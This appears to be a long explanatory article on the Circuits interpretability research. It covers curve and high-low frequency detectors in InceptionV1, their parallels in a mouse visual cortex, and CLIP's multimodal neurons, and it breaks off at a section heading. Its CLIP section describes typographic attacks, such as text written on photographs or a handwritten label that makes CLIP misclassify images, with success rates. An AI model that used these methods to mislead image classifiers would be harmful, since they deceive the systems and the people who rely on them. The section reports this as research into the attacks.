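The team also could not explain why the neurons are excited by short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. They called this combing. It affects line detectors as well, and it occurs in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, so it is not just an accident of ImageNet. There is weak evidence of it in a macaque's visual cortex. The team suggested several explanations without clearly favouring one. Combing may help the network detect curved objects that have perpendicular lines,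 such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. It might also help detect fur, or increase the contrast between a curve and its surroundings. Or it might only be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors. When the team used the neurons to trace outlines in photographs, combing left stray lines along the edges.

The ten neurons do not cover all orientations equally, despite the claim that they form a family. There are two large gaps between the preferred angles of the upward-facing neurons, and smaller gaps at the bottom. Other neurons in the layer, which the team called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two different angles and partly fill the gaps. Later researchers found further curve features there that no single neuron represents. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, concluded that the curve neurons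 all read from one continuous range of curve orientations. On that view, the ten neurons are samples of the feature, and the number ten is not especially significant.

### The algorithm in the weights

This evidence all concerns what the neurons respond to. The weights show how they detect curves, through a computation that spans five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. Gabor filters, which detect edges, feed neurons that respond to rough, short lines. These feed detectors for clearer lines and small curves, and the curve neurons in mixed3b combine the outputs of both.

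At each step, a detector for a larger shape has positive weights to detectors for smaller pieces, placed where those pieces would be if the larger shape were present. Each piece has to align with the tangent, the direction of the shape at that spot.

The weights connecting an early curve detector in mixed3a to a curve neuron in mixed3b form a five-by-five grid. If the two neurons respond most strongly to curves at the same angle, the large positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or close to zero. If they respond most strongly to opposite angles, the weights along that curve are negative. When the angles are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger towards one end of the curve, where the early detector fits the curve better.

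A small made-up example shows why both sets of weights are useful. Suppose a neuron detects arches, and its weights to an early arch detector are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 2 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its weights to an early detector for the opposite curve, a cup, are the same except that −2 replaces 2, and there is no constant. Like the real neurons in mixed3a, the two early detectors have echoes, so each responds to the other's curve at 0.3 times full strength. Both also give 0.3 for a straight line.

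In the first image, an arch lies exactly along the positive weights. The early arch detector's activations are 1 at each of the three top positions and 0.5 at each of the two ends, where the arch turns downwards, for a total of 4. The early cup detector's echoes add up to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. In the second image, the lowest part of a cup touches the three top positions, and its sides curve upwards out of the grid. In the third, a straight line runs along the top row.

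| Image | From the arch detector | From the cup detector | Sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 2 × 4 = 8 | −2 × 1.2 = −2.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Cup | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −2 × 3 = −6 | −4.2 | 0 |
| Straight line | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −2 × 0.9 = −1.8 | 0 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the output for the cup would be 1.8, so the later neuron would have the echo too. With them, the sum for the cup is well below zero. This fits two observations of real neurons: the echoes in mixed3a have disappeared by mixed3b, and curves at the wrong angle give 3b:379 its most negative values. In the example, a straight line produces no output. The real neurons also have positive weights to line detectors, which would explain their weak response to edges.

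The account leaves out the many small weights that nobody on the team could explain, although Olah and colleagues saw no sign in them of a second cause of firing. Some weights in the real circuit also deal with colour. Line detectors, for instance, fire more if the colour changes across the line. Olah explained in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that it doesn't matter which two colours are involved. This is why the optimized images of curves have vivid, contrasting colours on either side.

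### Explaining one neuron instead of ten

The team did not have to work out the circuit ten times. If someone rotates the grid in the example by 90 degrees, and replaces the early arch and cup detectors with those for curves facing left and right, the result is a detector for a sideways arch. The real neurons are related in roughly this way. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, called this equivariance, borrowing a term from mathematics. A function $f$ is equivariant if

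$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation $g$ in some set. Here $x$ is the image around one position, $f(x)$ is the list of the ten curve neurons' activations, and $g$ is a rotation by some number of tenths of a full turn. Rotating the image has the same effect as leaving it alone and moving each activation along to the next neuron in the family. Because of the gaps, this is only approximately true of the real neurons.

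The symmetry extends to the weights. If $W_{a \to b}$ is the weight from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$, and $T$ rotates both of them, including their positions, then

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

The weights between two curve detectors depend only on their relative angle. Olah and colleagues illustrated this with four detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart, in each of two layers. Each later detector is excited by the earlier one at the same angle and inhibited by the one at the opposite angle, and the curve formed by the weights rotates with the detectors. The researchers said they had chosen the four for their clean weights and even spacing.

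Equivariance reduces what someone has to understand about the whole curve circuit by a factor of about 50. As a rough illustration, two successive families of ten neurons have 100 grids of weights between them. If only the relative angle matters, ten of those grids are distinct. If the grids for intermediate angles simply fall between those for matching and opposing angles, someone who understands those two has the main idea of all 100.

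Convolution already provides a saving of this kind, since 3b:379 uses one set of weights at all 784 positions in its layer. A brain needs separate cells for each place in the visual field, and Olah and colleagues considered this difference one of the biggest and least discussed advantages of studying artificial networks. They compared natural equivariance to finding the same function pasted repeatedly into a computer program, where a reader who notices the copies needs only one explanation for all of them.

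They also tested whether they were imposing the pattern on the network. They trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half of the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the rest had to ignore rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 were real, similar ones should appear among the rotated sets. The new network did develop such sets, with detectors for curves, boundaries, fur parting in a given direction, and sharp bumps in an outline. Nobody had tuned this network, and its accuracy was "abysmal", so it is a poor guide to what a good equivariant network would learn, but the result still supports the team's theory.

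The saving has limits. Someone first has to find the families, which took the team a lot of work. One member may also be wired slightly differently from the others, which anyone who studies only one of them will miss. Above all, rotation matters mostly in the early layers. In the middle of InceptionV1, mirrored pairs, such as the left-facing and right-facing dog detectors, largely replace rotated copies. A mirrored pair halves the work at best, so the factor of 50 is a poor guide to how hard the rest of the network would be.

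### The hand-built copy

The most demanding test of the explanation was to build the circuit from it. Olah made a first version, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and set them by hand, following the algorithm without consulting the original values. The copy had about 50,000 parameters. Olah described it in his 2020 talk as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. A short program is enough because most of the neurons are rotated versions of a few templates.

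The team then showed the same drawn curves to both sets of neurons. The hand-built neurons responded much as the originals did over a range of radii and orientations. This is better evidence for the algorithm than a diagram of selected weights. Someone who looks only at the largest of 6,400 weights may find an irrelevant pattern, but a network built only from an irrelevant pattern would not detect curves.

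The hand-built copy did not reproduce the original's tolerance of colours and textures. According to *Curve Circuits*, the shape neurons in the real circuit are gradually combined with others that respond to texture and surface appearance. The copy captures the geometry, and it matched the original on drawings that mainly test geometry. Photographs also require the tolerance of colours and textures that it lacks. The match therefore shows that the algorithm is enough to detect clean curves, but not that it accounts for everything the original neurons do.

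Olah told 80,000 Hours that such hand-written weights could be spliced into the original network to replace the part they explained. He called this "a very high standard for understanding systems", and the circuit, at 50,000 parameters, was probably the largest that anyone had understood so carefully. Gabriel Goh's working definition from 2019 was stricter, requiring a readable replacement that could be used without reducing the network's accuracy. The team had expected to need a week for the ten neurons and spent months on them, but their copy still fell short of this definition because it could not handle colour and texture as the original did.

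## January 2021: high-low frequency detectors, and whether other networks and brains have them

While sorting the early layers of InceptionV1, the team found fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. A pattern's spatial frequency is how often it repeats over a given distance, so feathers have a high frequency and an out-of-focus hedge has a low one. The team had not expected these detectors. Curve detectors were unsurprising because neuroscientists already knew of similar cells in animals, and because it is easy to guess how a network might build a curve detector from edges.

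Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined this family of neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, partly to address the worry that the whole project might only ever explain features people would have guessed anyway. Olah and colleagues had at first found these neurons confusing, but came to see them as simple and useful. When a photographer focuses on a hummingbird, the background blurs. The bird may be no brighter than the background, and its feathers are full of small edges unrelated to its outline, but the change from fine detail to smooth blur still shows where the bird ends.

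### What the neurons respond to

The team optimized several different images for one of the neurons, number 136, and all of them had the same contrast between fine and smooth texture. The photographs that excite it most include the hummingbird, the lattice of a microphone in front of a blurred background, the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, the text of a watermark, and an MP3 player whose brushed metal meets its shiny screen. The neurons can therefore fire where no object ends, which is why Schubert and colleagues distinguished them from boundary detectors.

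For a more controlled test, the team generated artificial images with a high-frequency pattern in one half and a low-frequency pattern in the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, since nobody knew how large the difference had to be. Each neuron responded only to a limited range of orientations, but together the neurons covered all 360 degrees. The full range is necessary because half a turn moves the fine detail to the opposite side, whereas a straight line looks the same after half a turn.

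The team did not study these neurons as closely as it studied the curve detectors. It did not sort photographs by hand across the whole range of activations or build a copy of the circuit. The evidence against the neurons having a second function therefore comes mostly from optimized images and the photographs that activated them most strongly.

### How the weights give each neuron its direction

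A network could produce such a detector in at least two ways. The earlier neurons might already respond to a change of texture in one direction, much as early curve detectors respond to a curve at one angle. Or they might respond to fine or smooth texture at any orientation, and the direction might come from how the detector arranges them in space.

The weights support the second explanation. Most of the conv2d2 neurons with large weights to neuron 110 of mixed3a fall into two groups. One group excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the opposite. The same two groups connect to the other detectors in the family, with the pattern rotated to match each detector's direction. One group appears to respond to fine textures and the other to smooth ones.

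To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. If $W_{k,c,p}$ is the weight to detector $k$ from conv2d2 neuron $c$ at relative position $p$, then the approximation with two patterns is

$$W_{k,c,p} \approx h_c\,S_{k,p} + l_c\,T_{k,p}$$

Here $h_c$ and $l_c$ measure how much neuron $c$ contributes to each pattern. They cannot be negative, and all the detectors share them. $S_k$ and $T_k$ are small grids specific to detector $k$, and their values can have either sign. A detector with three-by-three grids has 1,728 weights to the 192 neurons of conv2d2. In the factored version, it has only 18 numbers of its own, plus the two shared lists of 192.

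The method returns as many patterns as the user asks for, so the evidence comes from what the two patterns respond to, not from their number. The team treated each pattern as a single neuron and optimized an image for it, which gave a generic fine texture for one and a smooth texture for the other. It then tested both patterns on synthetic images of uniform frequency. Their responses depended on the frequency but hardly on the orientation. The team named them the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency.

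For each detector, the two grids are nearly opposite. Wherever the HF-factor excites the detector, the LF-factor inhibits it, and the reverse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a detector's grid for the HF-factor is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its grid for the LF-factor is $-S$. Suppose also that each factor has a value of 1 where its kind of texture is present and 0 elsewhere. If the left column is fine and the right column is smooth, the fine texture contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the smooth texture contributes another 4, for a total of 8. If the sides are swapped, the total is −8, and ReLU turns it into 0. A texture that is fine everywhere gives 4 − 4 = 0, and so does one that is smooth everywhere. The detector works like an ordinary edge detector, except that it compares textures instead of brightness. Rotating the grid gives the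 detectors for other directions, another case of equivariance.

InceptionV1's design may make the two factors look unusually clear. The bottleneck before the three-by-three weights already limits each detector to a small number of combinations of earlier neurons, which is close to what the factorization assumes. The team found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, but did not report how much of the weights the two-factor approximation leaves out.

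One earlier neuron, conv2d2 181, fits less neatly. It responds to a contrast between textures, so it already has a spatial structure. If the detectors used that structure, the weights from conv2d2 181 to neuron 70 of mixed3a should form a positive stripe down the middle, where the two textures meet. Instead, the weights resemble those of an ordinary fine-texture neuron, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. Schubert and colleagues suggested that conv2d2 181 may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies. The HF-factor also has an odd, mild response to bright green and magenta, which may be why the optimized images have those colours only on their fine side.

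### How the next layer uses them

In mixed3b, high-low frequency detectors mainly help detect boundaries. Schubert and colleagues ranked that layer's neurons by the overall size of their weights to the family, and eight of the top 20 take part in boundary detection of some kind. The family also contributes to detectors for bumps, shapes resembling lines and curves, and a few textures.

Neuron 345 of mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, has strong positive weights to high-low frequency detectors for fine detail on the left and to those for fine detail on the right, so its response depends little on which side is fine. This makes sense because an object ends at its outline whether the object or the background is in focus.

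An abrupt change of texture in the middle of a region suggests that the region is not one continuous surface. Some neurons in mixed3b also have negative weights to high-low frequency detectors, at the places and angles where the shape each neuron detects should continue without a break.

### Other image networks

Universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, was the part of the 2020 programme with the least support. Earlier researchers had shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated. Olah and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, because detectors for different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies, would also be highly correlated. They wanted researchers to describe several features carefully, show that those exact features form in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

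Their own evidence fell well short of that. They had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They showed examples of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and the later, deeper ResNetV2-50, and called this evidence anecdotal.

In 2021 Schubert and colleagues made a better case for one of the two families. They found single neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 that resembled InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, and in each network the family covered the full circle of orientations. The neurons were also at similar depths, about 33% of the way through the layers in the two Inception networks and about 29% in the other two. This agreement is only rough, because each of AlexNet's few layers makes up more than a tenth of its depth.

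The weights are stronger evidence. When the team factorized them in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, it again found one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor, with nearly opposite grids. A neuron whose activity merely correlated with these detectors' would not be expected to have this structure. So for this family, the circuit recurs along with the feature, as the 2020 standard required.

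The sample was small, though, and the team did not say how many networks it searched or measure how closely the neurons matched. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes, the team found only candidate high-low frequency detectors, for three directions. The planned comparison of curve detectors across models never appeared in the Circuits thread. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors are also both in roughly the first third of InceptionV1, where the features are still close to lines and textures. Its later layers contain many neurons for parts of dogs, which would be of little use to a network that only has to recognise scenes.

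In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) still thought that many features of vision models seemed universal, and that universality would probably hold to some extent. If so, each universal feature would give researchers a starting point for understanding models that did not exist yet.

In May 2026, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* made a much larger comparison, covering 162 models with different architectures, training data and training objectives. Single neurons have no fixed counterparts from one model to another, so the researchers described each model's representation of images with 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. The models shared a set of dimensions that people can interpret. Architecture, objective or training data alone could not explain this, and neither could a model's size or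 performance.

This is good evidence that different vision models have something in common, and it doesn't depend on a few chosen examples. But it concerns dimensions of a whole representation and doesn't compare weights, so it supports a weaker claim than Olah and colleagues needed for their periodic table of visual features. A catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons would not transfer directly to a model that spreads the same features over its neurons differently.

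### The mouse visual cortex

Olah and colleagues had suggested another test of universality in 2020. If researchers found a feature in a network that neuroscientists didn't know about, and neuroscientists later found it in an animal, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors could not provide this test because neuroscientists already believed that brains contain them. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

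In March 2026 the University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* announced a new type of neuron in mice, with two parts that prefer different spatial frequencies. The press release does not mention artificial high-low frequency detectors, but the journal paper, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), cites the Distill article and says that the mouse neurons closely parallel the artificial ones. Ding, Tran and colleagues suggest in the paper that brains and artificial networks may both use this feature to detect boundaries.

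Their method resembled feature visualization. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They then trained a small convolutional network, which they called a digital twin, to predict each neuron's responses. With the twin they could optimize images for a real neuron. For each neuron they made 20 images that differed as much as possible while keeping its predicted response to each at or above 85% of its response to the single best image. When they showed such images to the mice, the same neurons responded at about 75% of that level on average.

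Often, the 20 images for a neuron showed that one part of its field of view could contain any piece of a certain texture, while the other part had to contain a specific pattern in a specific place. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did, and in about 5% it responded best to coarser detail.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the neurons respond to boundaries. They took photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked, and replaced the bird and the background with stripes. The twin predicted that 99.1% of 1,200 neurons would respond most strongly to an image that contained a boundary. The stripes on the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in fineness for 39.2% of the neurons, and in both fineness and angle for another 38.3%.

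The mice never saw the striped images, so these percentages are predictions. The twin is itself a convolutional network, so the preference could have come from the twin and not from the mouse. As a control, Ding and colleagues simulated the two classic types of cell in the visual cortex, which respond to edges in brightness, and trained twins of the same design on them. Most of the simulated cells preferred stripes without any boundary, so the design alone does not produce the result.

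The mouse neurons only partly resemble InceptionV1's. In the mouse, the fixed part prefers a particular pattern, and the frequency of the image there only weakly predicts the response (median correlation −0.14), whereas InceptionV1's LF-factor responds to low frequencies in general. The mouse neurons also tolerate shifts much more on one side than on the other, a difference Schubert and colleagues did not report. Ding and colleagues did not show the same images to both kinds of neuron, which would have been the most direct comparison. If the parallel holds, it would at least rule out the idea that high-low frequency detectors are just a product of how photographers use focus, because mice do not learn to see from photographs.

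Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) stated the parallel more boldly in the preprint of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, writing in the abstract that "universal visual representations" may govern biological and artificial systems alike. In the journal version, the comparison appears only in the discussion.

Nobody has yet tested whether the circuits also match. Schubert and colleagues could read the weight of every input to a detector from a file, but Ding and colleagues had only a partial wiring map of one mouse's cortex, which let them study the outgoing connections of 19 neurons. To find out how a mouse neuron gets its two parts, they would need to trace many of the inputs to the same neuron, which they expect to become possible as work on the map continues.

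## March 2021: neurons in CLIP that respond to photographs, drawings and words

InceptionV1 was trained only on images labeled with object names, so even its late neurons mostly detect objects and their parts. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that many neurons near the end of the part of CLIP that processes images respond to one concept whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or an image of a written word. The team called these multimodal neurons.

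### Learning from captions

CLIP has two halves, one for images and one for text. In the versions the team studied, the image half is a convolutional network. The text half is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Each half turns its input into a list of numbers, and training adjusts both so that an image and its caption get similar lists.

Suppose a batch contains several images with lists $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and their captions with lists $t_1, t_2, \dots$. The similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ is

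$$s_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot t_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|t_j\|}$$

and the probability that the model assigns to caption $j$ for image $i$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\tau s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\tau s_{ik}}}$$

where $\tau$ is a single number that sets how sharply the model distinguishes between captions. With made-up figures, let $\tau$ be 10, and let one image have similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to three captions. The probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first caption is the right one, training changes the weights to push the 67% higher. It does the same in the other direction, where the model has to pick the right image for each caption.

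A trained CLIP can classify images into categories it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Someone writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and CLIP turns each phrase and the image into a list of numbers. The image goes in the category whose phrase has the list closest to its own.

Training on captions encourages a network to learn more abstract features than training on object labels does. To caption a photograph of a stadium, someone has to recognise the sport and perhaps the players. An actor in a Spider-Man costume, a page from the comic and the film's logo share few edges or textures, but their captions are all likely to include "Spider-Man". The text side can be expected to learn features for such topics, as language models do. Either the text side has to give up these features, or the image side has to develop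 visual counterparts.

Goh and colleagues also looked at an experimental version of the model that learned to predict text instead of matching it to images. Its features seemed fairly similar, which suggests that learning from captions matters more than the exact training objective.

### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

In 2005 neuroscientists led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga reported electrode recordings of single neurons in the brains of epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name, but not to other names.

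Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the first counterpart in CLIP while looking through dataset examples. Neuron 244 in the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". The team contrasted it with a general person detector, neuron 483 of InceptionV1. That neuron responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

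The comparison to the brain is an analogy based on the kinds of image that excite each neuron. Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neurons", which some neuroscientists use for the human cells, because it might encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones. They compared CLIP's neurons to topics instead. A neuron for Barack Obama also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama, and a neuron for mornings fires for pictures of breakfast.

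### A catalogue of the last layer

The team found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP it examined, but concentrated on a medium-sized model, RN50x4, whose last convolutional layer has about 2,560 neurons. To get a first impression of each neuron, the team looked at images optimized to activate it, and at the photographs and English words (printed as images) that activated it most.

The team used these methods to classify a sample of 50 neurons from the last layer. It judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, though the team could interpret each thing separately. The team could not yet interpret the remaining 6%, or three neurons. These figures are encouraging for such an abstract layer, but the standard was much lower than for the curve detectors, because a neuron counted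 as interpretable if people could give it a sensible label after looking at what excites it.

Many of the polysemantic neurons had odd links between their meanings. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The words look alike, and the neuron seems to have generalised from the shared spelling in several directions. Neuron 55 of mixed4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cats and cars, has no such link. Goh and colleagues called the CLIP examples "conjoined" but could not rule out coincidence. (A general theory of polysemantic neurons followed in 2022.)

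Neurons that respond to so many kinds of image caused trouble for feature visualization. The optimizer tended either to mix several kinds into a meaningless picture or to show only one of them. Goh therefore developed a way to steer it towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text. He first trained a simple classifier on an early layer to tell images of that theme from ordinary ones. If $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the early layer, $f$ is the rest of the computation up to the neuron, and $w$ is the classifier's list of weights, the optimizer looks for an image $x$ that maximises

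$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, $\nabla f$ measures how much increasing each early activation would raise the neuron's activation, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The second term therefore rewards signs of the theme mainly where they also excite the neuron. With faces as the theme, the images for emotion neurons showed faces that were smiling, crying or wide-eyed with shock. These images are good evidence of what kind of face excites a neuron, but not of how much the neuron's response depends on faces, because the researcher chose faces as the theme.

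#### People

CLIP uses a combination of neurons to represent most of the people it can recognise. Those with a neuron of their own tend to appear often online and provoke strong reactions. One neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. Another responds to Hitler's face, to Nazi symbols and, loosely, to German food. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model. OpenAI had collected the training data in 2019, and the team thought data from 2016 would probably have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton too.

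#### Places

Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, to local buildings, clothing, wildlife and writing, and to faces of the region's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the matching part of a world map, even without labels. The regions range in size from the whole Northern Hemisphere to the West Coast of the United States.

To estimate how many neurons respond to geographical regions, the team checked the five printed words that activated each neuron most. In 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, all five were geographical. This count misses neurons that respond to words like "hockey", which suggests Canada, and the team estimated the share at about 4%, or up to 8% on a looser definition. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to include it in one for Europe. So similar kinds of neuron recur across CLIP models,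 but a list made for one model would not exactly fit another.

#### Emotions

Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. The happiness neuron fires for smiles and words like "joy", and the surprise neuron fires for "OMG!" and shocked faces that are mostly hidden. A neuron the team labelled "mental illness" responds most strongly to words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho", and more weakly to sad faces and pictures of drugs. Sport and music events inhibit it most.

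#### Harmful associations

Some of the associations were ugly. In its announcement of the research, OpenAI listed a neuron for the Middle East that is associated with terrorism, a neuron for immigration that responds to Latin America, and one that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues also found the first kind of association in a test that did not depend on their interpretation of one neuron. They printed words as images, took the activations of the whole layer and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Among words that did not contain "terror", "Muslims" was the closest to "terrorist", with a similarity of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

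### Weak and strong responses

For a few neurons, the team looked at more than the top examples, using the method Nick Cammarata had applied to curve detector 3b:379. He took about 650 images whose effects on the Trump neuron ranged from strong inhibition to strong excitation, and sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. They included photographs, caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

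The most strongly negative activations came from images of Martin Luther King Jr., rainbow flags, the video game Fortnite, and musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each, without looking at their activations first. These images reliably produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero.

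The team also searched for photographs of public figures giving speeches. The neuron fired most for Trump and more weakly for people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. This pattern fits a neuron for a topic centred on Trump better than one that detects only his face.

One of RN50x4's three Africa neurons responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, and the printed word that activated it most was "Ghana". But among more than 400 labelled images, those that activated it moderately mostly showed people of African descent. Moderate activations are far more common than strong ones, so someone who looked only at the top images would have taken the neuron for a detector of national symbols and missed what it responds to most of the time. Goh and colleagues suggested that the neuron combines the weak evidence about region in almost every picture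 of a person with rarer, nearly conclusive evidence such as a flag.

As with 3b:379, the labels cannot show how many relevant images a neuron misses. Few neurons were studied this way, and the labels for most of the catalogue are based on the top examples and optimized images.

### Sums of neurons

To find out how much these neurons contribute to classification, the team trained an ImageNet classifier on top of CLIP's neurons and forced most of its weights to zero, so that each category used only three neurons on average. The classifier put the right label among its first five guesses for 56.4% of images. That is far below InceptionV1's roughly 90% with one crop per image, but the classifier used only about 3,000 weights for 1,000 categories.

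There are few enough weights for people to read them all. Neurons for birds count towards "bald eagle", "magpie" and "albatross", and neurons for stringed instruments count towards "cello" and "banjo". An underwater neuron connects a group of categories that have only water in common. These groupings roughly resemble the hierarchy from which ImageNet's makers took their labels, although CLIP had never been trained on those labels. Goh and colleagues did not measure the resemblance.

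They then did something similar for phrases. CLIP compares an image with a phrase at the very end, after an extra layer has combined the positions in the image. Leaving out that layer's effect on positions, the score is approximately

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^\top\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations of the last convolutional layer, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the list for the phrase, and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. For any given phrase, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ is then a list with one weight per neuron. In effect, someone who types a phrase builds a new classifier, and these weights show which neurons it uses.

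The team applied this to sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", using a long list of emotion words. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and the weights suggested that the model combines neurons to represent the rest. For each word, a statistical procedure picked out the few neurons that best distinguished it from the others. "Jealous" came out as the neuron for success plus the one for grumpiness, "bored" as relaxed plus grumpy, "surprised" as celebration plus shock, and "intimate" as a soft smile plus a heart, minus sickness.

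Some of the sums were less harmless. The sum for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, and the one for "confident" included a neuron for overweight people. A researcher who tested only whether CLIP labels emotions correctly might never notice this, which is one reason to look at the neurons.

Goh and colleagues called their approximation "somewhat extreme", so they tested it. For each published sum, they took the neuron with the largest weight, raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This shows that the top neuron has the predicted effect, but not that the whole sum is right. The published sums are also simplified descriptions of much longer lists, from which the team removed by hand neurons that responded to fragments of text.

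### Attacks with pen and paper

If a neuron responds to both an object and a word, the written word should be able to substitute for the object. RN50x4's finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the classifier uses that neuron as evidence for "piggy bank". Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog therefore raises the score for "piggy bank". The team called this a typographic attack.

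To measure how often such attacks work, Chelsea Voss and the team printed text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the classifier's top category to the intended one. Without added text, the classifier labeled 74.2% of the images correctly.

| Intended category | Added text | How the team found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
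|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | From a neuron | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | By trying category names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | From a neuron | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | From a neuron | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Handwriting on real objects also worked. When the team stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

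This prediction came only partly from studying the neurons. According to the article's contribution notes, Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. Anyone who knew that much could have tried writing "shark" on a photograph. Studying the neurons led to the less obvious attacks, which use text that does not name the category, such as the "$$$" that someone who had not seen the finance neuron would have had little reason to try.

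#### Is it a mistake?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, liked the finding but objected to the suggestion that CLIP was making an elementary mistake. The photograph contains both an apple and the word "iPod". CLIP had to complete a caption with a single ImageNet category, so it might have represented both and still chosen "iPod". Shah warned against saying that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod". The writer Gwern Branwen replied that others had already shown that better prompts greatly weakened the attacks, so the information about the apple must still be there. Branwen thought these were attacks only in the loosest sense, and that CLIP deserved credit for being able to read.

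A later retest suggests that generic improvements to the prompt are not enough. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For each photograph, a model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. The researchers averaged 32 phrasings for each option, such as "a blurry photo of the clock". RN50x4, the model that Goh's team had studied, chose the object in 98.19% of cases when the word was covered up, and in 32.90% when it was visible. With the word visible, the model therefore chose it about two thirds of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

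This answers only part of the objection. None of the phrasings described an object with a note beside it, so the model still could not indicate that both were present. But many real applications of CLIP also require one label, so the effect matters there whatever the model represents internally. Typographic attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models of this general type, and OpenAI's original CLIP models were among the worst. Some large chat models that accept images lost much less. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 99.48% to 96.82%. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the chat models' prompts made little difference.

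#### Switching off the reading

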